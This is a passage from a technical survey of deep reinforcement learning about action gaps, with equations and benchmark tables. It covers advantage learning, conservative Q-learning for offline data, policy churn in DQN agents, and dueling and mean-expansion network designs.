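| Space Invaders | 23% | 28% | 21% |
| Pixelcopter | 40% | 45% | 31% |
| Mean | 20% | 46% | 44% |

Breakout accounts for almost two thirds of the difference between clipped and plain advantage learning. On Seaquest and Space Invaders, the clipped agent's action gaps were between those of DQN and advantage learning, and its state values settled faster than advantage learning's but more slowly than DQN's. The clipped agent beat plain advantage learning on nine of 12 full Atari games, with three runs and one million training steps. Zhang and colleagues tuned $c$ separately for each of these games but kept $\alpha$ fixed, which favours their method.

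Gan and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for advantage learning and both coefficients for their own method on each game.

| Mean score | DQN | Advantage learning | Smoothing | Munchausen-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 189.1 | 224.7 | 234.3 | 220.3 |
| Asterix | 22.2 | 21.1 | 35.4 | 25.8 |
| Breakout | 18.9 | 20.3 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Freeway | 60.8 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| Seaquest | 25.3 | 28.3 | 34.7 | 41.2 |
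| Space Invaders | 87.4 | 107.0 | 155.6 | 110.3 |

The smoothed agent learned more slowly at first and overtook the others later, as the bound suggests. Its measured gaps were two to three times those of DQN, close to the predicted factor of 3. It beat advantage learning on all six full Atari games, but on Seaquest plain DQN scored 4,682, against 2,295 for smoothing and 1,242 for advantage learning.

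The clearest sign of trouble in these games is in MinAtar's Asterix, where advantage learning with $\alpha = 0.9$ had a final score of 16.2, below DQN's 22.2. Its action gaps rose sharply early in training and later shrank. Gan and colleagues conclude that the early gaps favoured the wrong actions. This is plausible, but neither paper measured how often the greedy action was wrong. Clipping also helped Munchausen-DQN, which already limits its penalty, less than it helped advantage learning, and this supports their conclusion.

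The scores alone are weaker evidence. Smoothing could help by steadying the state values, whether or not the penalty is ever applied to the best action. Gan and colleagues did not include $\alpha = 0$ in their search, which would have shown the effect of smoothing alone. The baseline results also differ between papers. At $\alpha = 0.9$ on MinAtar's Seaquest, advantage learning beat DQN by 63% in one paper and scored 11% below it in the other.

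### Actions that the data do not contain

An agent that interacts with its environment will eventually try an action it overrates and discover the error. When an agent learns from a fixed dataset, it can't test its estimates this way, and the maximum in its targets keeps selecting overrated actions.

The learned values may have no gap to widen. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared networks trained on actions within 0.5 of the optimum with networks trained on actions within 0.05 of it. The actions in the narrower dataset all have nearly the same value, and the networks trained on it learned values that were flat across the whole range of actions, so actions absent from the data looked as good as the best ones.

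Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, widen the gap between recorded and unseen actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the usual squared error:

$$\alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(x,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\big[Q(x,a)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi_\beta(a|x)$ is the share of the recorded actions in state $x$ that are $a$, and $\mu$ is a policy that favours actions with high current estimates. The term lowers the values of the actions that $\mu$ picks and raises those in the data. With an exact table, the result of one update is

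$$Q_{k+1}(x,a) = TQ_k(x,a) - \alpha\left[\frac{\mu(a|x)}{\pi_\beta(a|x)} - 1\right]$$

where $T$ now uses the agent's current policy at the next state. Suppose the data contain two actions in a ratio of 80:20 and $\mu$ picks each half the time. The common action gains $0.375\alpha$ and the rare one loses $1.5\alpha$. The average change over the data is zero, and the average change under $\mu$ is $-0.56\alpha$.

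The core of the gap-expanding theorem is that, in every state, if $\alpha$ is large enough, the average value of the recorded actions exceeds that of $\mu$'s actions by more than it would under exact Bellman updates. The correction leaves the average value under $\pi_\beta$ unchanged and lowers the average under $\mu$ by $\alpha\sum_a(\mu-\pi_\beta)^2/\pi_\beta$, which is positive whenever the two policies differ. Errors from earlier updates may favour $\mu$'s actions, so $\alpha$ has to be large enough to outweigh them. The printed proof reverses the sign of this error term, but the conclusion holds.

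The theorem helps because the penalty on an unseen action grows when the network overestimates its value, since $\mu$ then picks that action more often. Advantage learning, by contrast, does not penalise whichever action currently looks best. However, CQL is biased. While $\alpha$ is positive, it converges not to $Q^*$ but to the best policy for a return that includes a penalty for departing from the data.

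Kumar and colleagues measured the gap on data from a simulated hopping robot by subtracting the estimate for the recorded action from the highest estimate among randomly drawn actions. The gap was generally negative under CQL, so recorded actions ranked higher. It was positive under BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the data but does not constrain the values. On expert data, BEAR's gap kept rising, and its performance eventually collapsed.

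CQL outscored earlier methods by the most on mixed datasets. On a mixture of random and expert data for the hopping robot, it scored 110.5 and the best earlier method scored 11.1, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. With 1% of a DQN agent's experience on the Atari game Q*bert, CQL scored 14,012 and the best alternative scored 384. On datasets from a single policy, it scored about the same as earlier methods.

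### When the best action is rare in the data

CQL's penalty depends on how common an action is in the data, regardless of how good the action is. If the data rarely contain the best action, CQL penalises that action, as in the example at the start of this section.

Take one state with no future reward and two actions whose values differ by $g$, and let the better one make up a share $b$ of the data. The charge for departing from the data is $\alpha\sum_a\pi(\pi/\pi_\beta-1)$. Maximising the expected reward minus this charge gives a policy that picks the better action with probability

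$$p = b + \frac{b(1-b)\,g}{2\alpha}$$

up to a maximum of 1. For $g = 1$:

| Share of the better action in the data | Share in the learned policy at α = 0.25 | Largest α at which the policy always takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 52% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 14.5% | 0.025 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.005 |

More data of the same kind does not help, because $p$ depends only on the shares. Lowering $\alpha$ helps here but weakens the protection in every other state.

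Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, built a maze to show this conflict. In its narrow corridors, nearly all recorded moves go the right way, and deviating from them means hitting a wall. In its wide rooms, the recorded moves wander, and few lead to the goal. CQL with a strong penalty imitated the wandering and got stuck in the rooms, while CQL with a weak penalty hit the walls in the corridors. They also proved that when some states require much larger departures from the data than others, the guaranteed safe improvement over the recorded policy is limited, even with the best single $\alpha$.

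The proposed fix, ReDS, also pushes down the values of actions that are common in the data but estimated to be poor, so they no longer compete with the rare good ones. It solved the maze in 80% of attempts. In larger mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 73 and 53 on the two datasets with the most uneven behaviour, where CQL scored 55 and 42. On one of the two less uneven datasets, it scored 45 against CQL's 50. These comparisons used three runs and picked each method's best checkpoint by its true performance.

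### Adjusting the penalty to the data

The best strength also depends on the dataset as a whole. *ACL-QL* (2024) found that CQL with $\alpha = 20$ earned higher returns on expert data and lower ones on random data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as the common range for a fixed $\alpha$, and also describes adjusting $\alpha$ during training according to the gap between unseen and recorded actions. This adjustment fits $\alpha$ to the dataset but still applies the same $\alpha$ in every state.

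Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the excess pessimism by replacing the one-step Bellman target with one that follows the recorded trajectory for several steps. The learned values settle closer to those of the policy that produced the data, which keeps the agent near the data with less underestimation. Their method significantly outperformed one-step methods on D4RL, the standard benchmark for learning from fixed datasets.

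*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) varies the pessimism from state to state. It builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates unseen actions and instead sets each state's value towards the upper end of the values of the recorded actions. A parameter controls how far towards the upper end, and UNIQ lowers it where several value networks disagree, which suggests sparse data, and raises it where they agree.

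On nine robot tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2, against 81.6 for IQL and 78.3 for CQL. EDAC, which uses a much larger ensemble of networks, reached 92.9. The lead over IQL is uncertain, because on one hopping dataset the full method scored 101.6 in the main results, averaged over three runs, but 59.3 in the single-run ablation. The adaptation is also incomplete, because a second penalty, on targets where the networks disagree, still has to be set separately for each task. At full strength, this penalty cut the score on the same hopping dataset from 58.1 to 13.7.

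## Small gaps inside deep networks: changing greedy actions and network designs, 2016 to 2026

In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) trained a Double DQN agent on the Atari game Seaquest. Across the states the agent visited, its average estimated state value was about 15, and the average estimated gap between the values of the two best actions was about 0.04, less than 0.3% of the state value. If the true gaps are this small, the half-gap rule guarantees the right choice only when every estimate is accurate to within about 0.02.

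Small action gaps are unsurprising in a game with 15 decisions a second, because the agent can usually correct a wrong move a fraction of a second later. Wang and colleagues warned that a little noise in the updates could reorder the actions and make the agent's policy switch abruptly. Later work measured how often this happens, and several groups redesigned the network so that learning the large value common to all actions no longer interferes with learning the small differences between them.

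### How one update changes choices elsewhere

Because a network uses the same weights for every state, an update in one state also changes the values in others. Suppose training corrects an error $\delta$ (the target minus the estimate) for action $a$ in state $x$, with learning rate $\eta$. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value*, show that the value of action $b$ in another state $y$ then changes by approximately

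$$\Delta Q(y,b) \approx \eta\,\delta\;\nabla Q(y,b)\cdot\nabla Q(x,a)$$

Here $\nabla Q$ is the list of derivatives of a value with respect to all the weights. The dot product is large when the two values depend strongly on the same weights. In a table, it is 1 for the updated entry and 0 for every other entry.

The greedy action in $y$ changes only if the update raises another action's value, relative to the greedy action's value, by more than the gap. For example, suppose "up" leads "fire" by 0.04 in state $y$, and an update raises the value of "fire" in state $x$ by 0.2. If half of this increase carries over to "fire" in $y$ and a fifth of it to "up", the two values rise by 0.10 and 0.04, and "fire" moves ahead by 0.02. With a gap of 0.5, the same update would not have changed the greedy action. A real training step combines the errors of a batch of transitions, 32 in DQN, and each of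 them shifts the values in $y$.

### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured the policy change of an update, which they defined as the share of states in which the greedy action differs before and after it. This is easy to measure in an agent with a target network. One update after the agent refreshes the target network, the online and target networks differ by only that update, so one can compare their greedy actions on states from the replay memory.

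In tests on 15 Atari games with three runs each, Double DQN changed its greedy action in about 9% of states per update. A version of R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network and 192 parallel copies gathering data, changed its greedy action in about 6%. DQN makes around ten million updates in a full training run, so the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one. For comparison, a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits changed its label for an average image about ten times during training.

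Most of these changes cannot be improvements, since in Pong about 5% of greedy actions still changed at every update after the agent's score had levelled off. The changes also seem to affect some states much more than others. In R2D2, policies 100 updates apart generally differed in 20% to 60% of states, not much more than policies 20 updates apart.

Schaul and colleagues then tested possible causes of churn one at a time. Churn stayed high when they trained on data from a fixed policy and when they replaced the moving Q-learning targets with fixed returns. Adding redundant actions made little difference. Churn dropped sharply only when they froze all the layers except the last, which turns the learner into a linear function of fixed features. They concluded that churn probably requires both a non-linear network in which each update can affect all states and actions and a noisy learning process.

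### How much of the churn small gaps explain

If small gaps contribute to churn, a rule that widens them should reduce it. Schaul and colleagues compared Double DQN with advantage learning on five games. Advantage learning consistently had larger gaps and substantially less churn. Within each algorithm, churn was also lower in the games, runs and training stages where gaps were larger.

This is the most direct evidence that gaps affect the stability of the greedy action in deep networks, but it does not isolate the effect of gap size. Advantage learning also averages the noise of many past updates, which should itself make its ranking of the actions steadier. A lot of churn also remained.

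Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball, has few enough states to compute $Q^*$ exactly. After the agent had learned to play perfectly, most of the remaining churn was in states where the true gap is zero, such as those with the ball still high above the paddle. This churn does not hurt performance, because many policies are optimal. Churn in states with a positive gap became rarer as training went on.

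On Atari, Schaul and colleagues found that most of R2D2's switches in greedy action were between actions that do different things. This was true even in Pong, where many actions have the same effect because only moving up, moving down and staying still matter. Two different actions can still be almost equally good, so without the true values nobody can tell how many of the switches were action flips.

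### Changing actions as exploration

Schaul and colleagues found that changes in the greedy action can help an agent explore, whereas the rest of this history treats a wrong greedy action as a loss. They trained four versions of Double DQN. The agent acted with either the current network or the target network, which changes only every 120,000 frames, and it took random actions either 1% of the time or never.

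| Random actions | Network that picks the actions | Result on the 15 games |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | current | baseline |
| none | current | good performance on many games |
| 1% | target | worse on some games |
| none | target | collapse on most games |

So an agent that always takes its greedy action can explore well enough if that action keeps changing. All four versions still had the usual phase of mostly random play in the first 2% of training. R2D2 has no such phase, and without random actions it seemed to explore less well in about half of the games. It also goes through only about ten thousand different networks in training, compared with ten million for Double DQN.

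In ε-greedy exploration, each random action lasts only one step, whereas churn comes from changes to the network, which may alter the agent's actions over many steps. Churn also probably favours actions whose estimated values are close to the best. This is useful in games where a random action can be fatal, but less so when the agent is stuck and needs to try an action it rates poorly.

Little of the churn is necessary for this benefit. In another test, Schaul and colleagues used a separate copy of the network to pick the actions and varied how often they refreshed it. Refreshing it about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. Advantage learning without random actions also outscored Double DQN, although its greedy action changed less often.

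The bounds in the earlier sections still hold, but they measure only the value that a fixed policy loses through its wrong choices. During training, a wrong choice also yields data about an action that the agent would otherwise have ignored. If the gap is 0.04, the agent loses 0.04 in value, and the information may be worth more. Optimistic algorithms accept this kind of loss deliberately, while a deep agent incurs it as a side effect of noisy training.

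### Reducing churn

Tang and Berseth argue that churn can also build on itself. An update changes values in states outside the batch, these altered values change the agent's choices and later targets, and the resulting updates cause more unintended changes. Their method, CHAIN, takes a second batch $B$ from the replay memory at each step and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\lambda\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(y,b)\in B}\big(Q_t(y,b) - Q_{t-1}(y,b)\big)^2$$

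Here $Q_{t-1}$ is the network before the latest update, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training on the first batch moves values towards their targets, while the penalty on the second limits changes to other values.

They added the penalty to Double DQN on the MinAtar games, with six runs per game. In Breakout, the unintended changes in value and the share of changed greedy actions grew as updates accumulated, and the penalty reduced both significantly. The agent with the penalty also learned faster and reached higher final scores, most clearly on Asterix and Seaquest.

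These gains are compatible with the exploration results, because the penalty lowers churn without removing it, and most churn is unnecessary for exploration. They are weaker evidence that the switches themselves did harm, because the penalty also limits changes that raise the values of all actions in a state equally. Such changes cannot affect the ranking, so steadier targets could account for some of the improvement.

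Tang and Berseth also tested TD3 and SAC, two agents for continuous control that have a separate policy network. Penalising changes in the value network improved these agents only slightly, while penalising changes in the policy network often helped more, possibly because the policy acts on the environment directly.

### Gaps and churn in one strong agent

*Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) measured its agent's action gaps and churn after removing one component at a time. The measurements used the final agents after 200 million frames of Phoenix, a shooting game in which the player must dodge many projectiles, and were averaged over three runs.

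| Agent on Phoenix | Action gap | Churn per update | Score | Score with 1% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.282 | 3.8% | 330,000 | 194,000 |
| Without the Munchausen term | 0.055 | 11.0% | 184,000 | 70,000 |
| Without IQN (the distributional estimates) | 0.180 | 0.5% | 187,000 | 110,000 |
| Without the larger network | 0.215 | 4.5% | 21,000 | 13,000 |
| Without the extra pooling layer | 0.264 | 4.2% | 406,000 | 171,000 |

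Removing the Munchausen term shrank the gap to a fifth of its size and almost tripled churn, as expected from the theory of gap-widening rules. Removing IQN also shrank the gap, but churn nearly disappeared. Churn therefore must depend on how far each update moves the values as well as on the size of the gap.

Neither the gap nor the churn predicts the score. The agent without the larger network and the agent without the pooling layer had fairly similar gaps and churn, but one scored almost 20 times as much as the other. Occasional wrong actions can lower the score a lot in this game. As the last column shows, taking a random action 1% of the time cut the full agent's score by about 40%.

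These results are for one game. Across five games, the larger network contributed far more to the agent's performance than any other component.

### Dueling networks

The penalties and learning rules above leave the network's basic task as it was. On Seaquest, it still has to output several numbers near 15 and get their differences of 0.04 right. Wang and colleagues changed the task by splitting the network in two. After the shared convolutional layers, one stream outputs a single number $V(x)$ and the other outputs a number $A(x,a)$ for each of the $n$ actions. The final layer combines them:

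$$Q(x,a) = V(x) + A(x,a) - \frac1n\sum_b A(x,b)$$

This dueling network separates state values from advantages, as Baird's advantage updating did with two separate functions, but any algorithm that trains a Q-network can train it.

The last term is necessary because $V + A$ alone doesn't determine $V$ and $A$ uniquely. One could add 100 to $V$ and subtract 100 from every $A$ without changing any Q-value. Wang and colleagues found that the plain sum performed poorly. Subtracting the largest $A$ would make $V$ the state value, as in Deep Advantage Updating, but they subtracted the mean because it made training more stable. Each advantage then only has to change as fast as the mean, rather than as fast as the advantage of the current best action. $V$ becomes the average action value, so "state value" no longer quite describes it.

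An error in $V$ is the same for every action, so it cannot change their order. Wang and colleagues therefore argued that the dueling design is robust to the noise that reorders actions. Their experiments tested value errors and scores, and later measurements suggest that the protection is partial. The R2D2 agent in the churn study has a dueling output layer, but its greedy action changed in 6% of states per update. The advantage stream uses the same lower layers for every state, so an update in one state can shift the advantages in another.

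Wang and colleagues first tested the dueling network in a corridor of 70 states, where they could compute the exact values of the fixed policy that the networks had to learn to evaluate. With five actions, the dueling network and an ordinary one learned about equally fast. When they added actions that do nothing, to make 10 and then 20, the dueling network learned faster than the ordinary one, by a wider margin with 20. Each update to an ordinary network trains the value of only one action, while every update to a dueling network also improves $V$, which all the actions share.

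The dueling network scored higher than an ordinary network of about the same size, trained the same way, on 43 of 57 Atari games, and on 26 of the 30 games with the full set of 18 actions. Its median human-normalised score was 152%, against 133% for the ordinary network. In the driving game Enduro, the dueling network's value output was most sensitive to the road and the horizon, where new cars appear. Its advantage output was sensitive to the picture mainly when a car was directly ahead and the choice of action mattered.

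### Regularised dueling and the mean-expansion layer

Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values*, kept the two streams but dropped the subtraction. Their method, regularised dueling Q-learning (RDQ), uses $Q = V + A$ and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[V(x)^2 + \sum_a A(x,a)^2\Big]$$

The penalty favours, of the many possible ways to split the Q-values, the one with the smallest numbers, in which $V$ equals the sum of the advantages. The idea is that a network's outputs start near zero, so smaller numbers should take fewer updates to reach.

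The value-sharing layer from the section on short time steps, which Nagarajan and colleagues call the mean-expansion layer, gets the same shared value without a second stream. In its general form, it turns the network's outputs $z_a$ into Q-values as follows:

$$q_a = z_a + \frac{k}{n}\sum_b z_b$$

The layer adds $k$ times the mean of the $z$'s to each $z$. With two actions, $k = 2$ and $z$'s of (3, 1), the mean is 2, so the layer adds 4 to both and produces (7, 5). The difference between the actions is still 2, but the mean has grown from 2 to 6. Setting $k = 0$ gives an ordinary Q-network. The default is $k = n$.

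Each design represents the Q-values (7, 5) differently:

| Design | Numbers the network has to produce | Sum of their squares |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-network | 7, 5 | 74 |
| Dueling network | V = 6, A = 1 and −1 | 38 |
| RDQ | V = 4, A = 3 and 1 | 26 |
| Mean-expansion layer, k = 2 | 3, 1 | 10 |

RDQ and the layer use the same residuals and the same shared value of 4. RDQ learns that value as a separate output, while the layer computes it from the residuals.

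### Fast shared values, slow differences

The designs differ from Q-learning mainly in how far one update moves the values of the actions that the agent did not take. Daley and colleagues worked out the dueling updates for exact tables, and Nagarajan and colleagues did the same for their layer. Combining each set of updates into Q-values gives the following changes for four actions, in units of the learning rate times the error.

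| Method | Action taken | Each other action | Average over the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dueling | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| RDQ, without the penalty | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Mean-expansion layer, k = 4 | 7 | 6 | 6.25 |

In every row, the value of the action taken moves by exactly one unit more than the others. All four methods therefore adjust the differences between actions at the same speed, but the new designs adjust the shared level faster. Lee (2026) describes the tabular dueling method similarly in *Spectral Analysis of Dueling Q-Learning*, with the value and advantage updates acting as separate gains on the common and action-specific parts of the Q-values. Lee also bounds the method's expected error after a finite number of sampled updates.

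Schaul and colleagues describe a case where this affects churn. Two actions have almost equal true values, both far above their starting estimates, and the agent updates them in turn, so each update lifts one action's estimate above the other's. Suppose the true values are 10 and 9.99, the estimates start at 0 and 0.05, and the learning rate is 0.01. With Q-learning, the greedy action changes at every update for about 350 updates. With the mean-expansion layer at $k = 2$, this lasts only about 60 updates, because the shared level reaches 10 much sooner.

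Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.05 would need only about 70 updates in this example, but each noisy target would move the difference between the actions five times as far. Learning the shared level quickly and the differences slowly avoids this trade-off.

In these designs, the updates to the parts add up, which limits how high the learning rate can be. In a test with four states and up to 18 actions, Daley and colleagues found that both dueling methods learned the values far more efficiently than Q-learning. But they became unstable at a learning rate of 0.5, because one update at that rate already moves the taken action's value about the whole way to its target. The layer amplifies updates much more. With 18 actions and $k = 18$, the taken action's value moves by 21 units and the others by 20. When Nagarajan and colleagues raised $k$ without lowering the learning rate, performance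 eventually dropped dramatically.

### Results on MinAtar and on 57 Atari games

On the five MinAtar games, with 30 runs per game, Daley and colleagues found that neither DQN nor the dueling network was clearly better. RDQ did significantly better than both on all five games, even though the researchers had not tuned the strength of its penalty. RDQ has the same architecture as the dueling network, so its advantage over that network comes from how it divides the values between the streams.

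Nagarajan and colleagues then ran all these designs on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game, sticky actions and the full set of 18 actions. Their DQN was a modern version that uses the Adam optimiser and the squared error. With the mean-expansion layer, it passed plain DQN's best aggregate score after just under 20 million of the 50 million training steps. The layer had a smaller effect on IQN, which needed about two thirds of the run to match plain IQN's best. RDQ scored higher than the layer, but it used a larger network and an extra term in the loss.

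The dueling network did not outperform this DQN. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that its benefits may have depended on the older optimiser and loss of 2015. This fits the Munchausen experiments, in which changing the optimiser alone greatly improved DQN. The layer, by contrast, also improved a DQN with the older optimiser and loss.

The aggregate results hide large differences between games. These are mean scores over the last three evaluations:

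| Game | DQN | Dueling | Mean-expansion layer | RDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 4,620 | 9,953 | 7,156 | 18,852 |
| Asterix | 11,726 | 13,976 | 17,453 | 24,383 |
| Defender | 9,261 | 9,195 | 22,271 | 13,766 |
| Up'n Down | 10,570 | 46,006 | 20,122 | 29,311 |
| H.E.R.O. | 26,143 | 27,789 | 20,885 | 19,005 |
| Venture | 1,209 | 0 | 239 | 208 |

All three designs beat DQN on Seaquest, the game with the gap of 0.04, but did much worse on Venture, where advantage learning and Double DQN had also lowered scores in the earlier experiments.

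### Why the gaps grew

Nagarajan and colleagues also compared DQN's value estimates with and without the layer. DQN overestimated values in all 57 games, and the layer reduced the overestimation in every game, in some so much that the agent underestimated. The layer also increased the relative action gap, which they computed on batches from the replay memory throughout training, in a large majority of the games.

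Part of this growth may only reflect the fall in the Q-values. The layer just represents the same Q-values in another form, so with an exact table, Q-learning would converge to $Q^*$ and the same gaps with or without it. Any real widening must therefore come from how a network trains when its outputs are residuals. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the network no longer has to use most of its capacity to represent a large value common to all actions, so it can fit the differences between actions better. They have not tested this, and the cause is still unknown.

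Measuring the absolute gaps and the churn of agents with the layer would help separate these explanations. If the layer only lowers the shared level, the relative gap would grow, but the greedy action would change as often as before. If the network fits the differences better, the greedy action should change less often in states where the choice matters.
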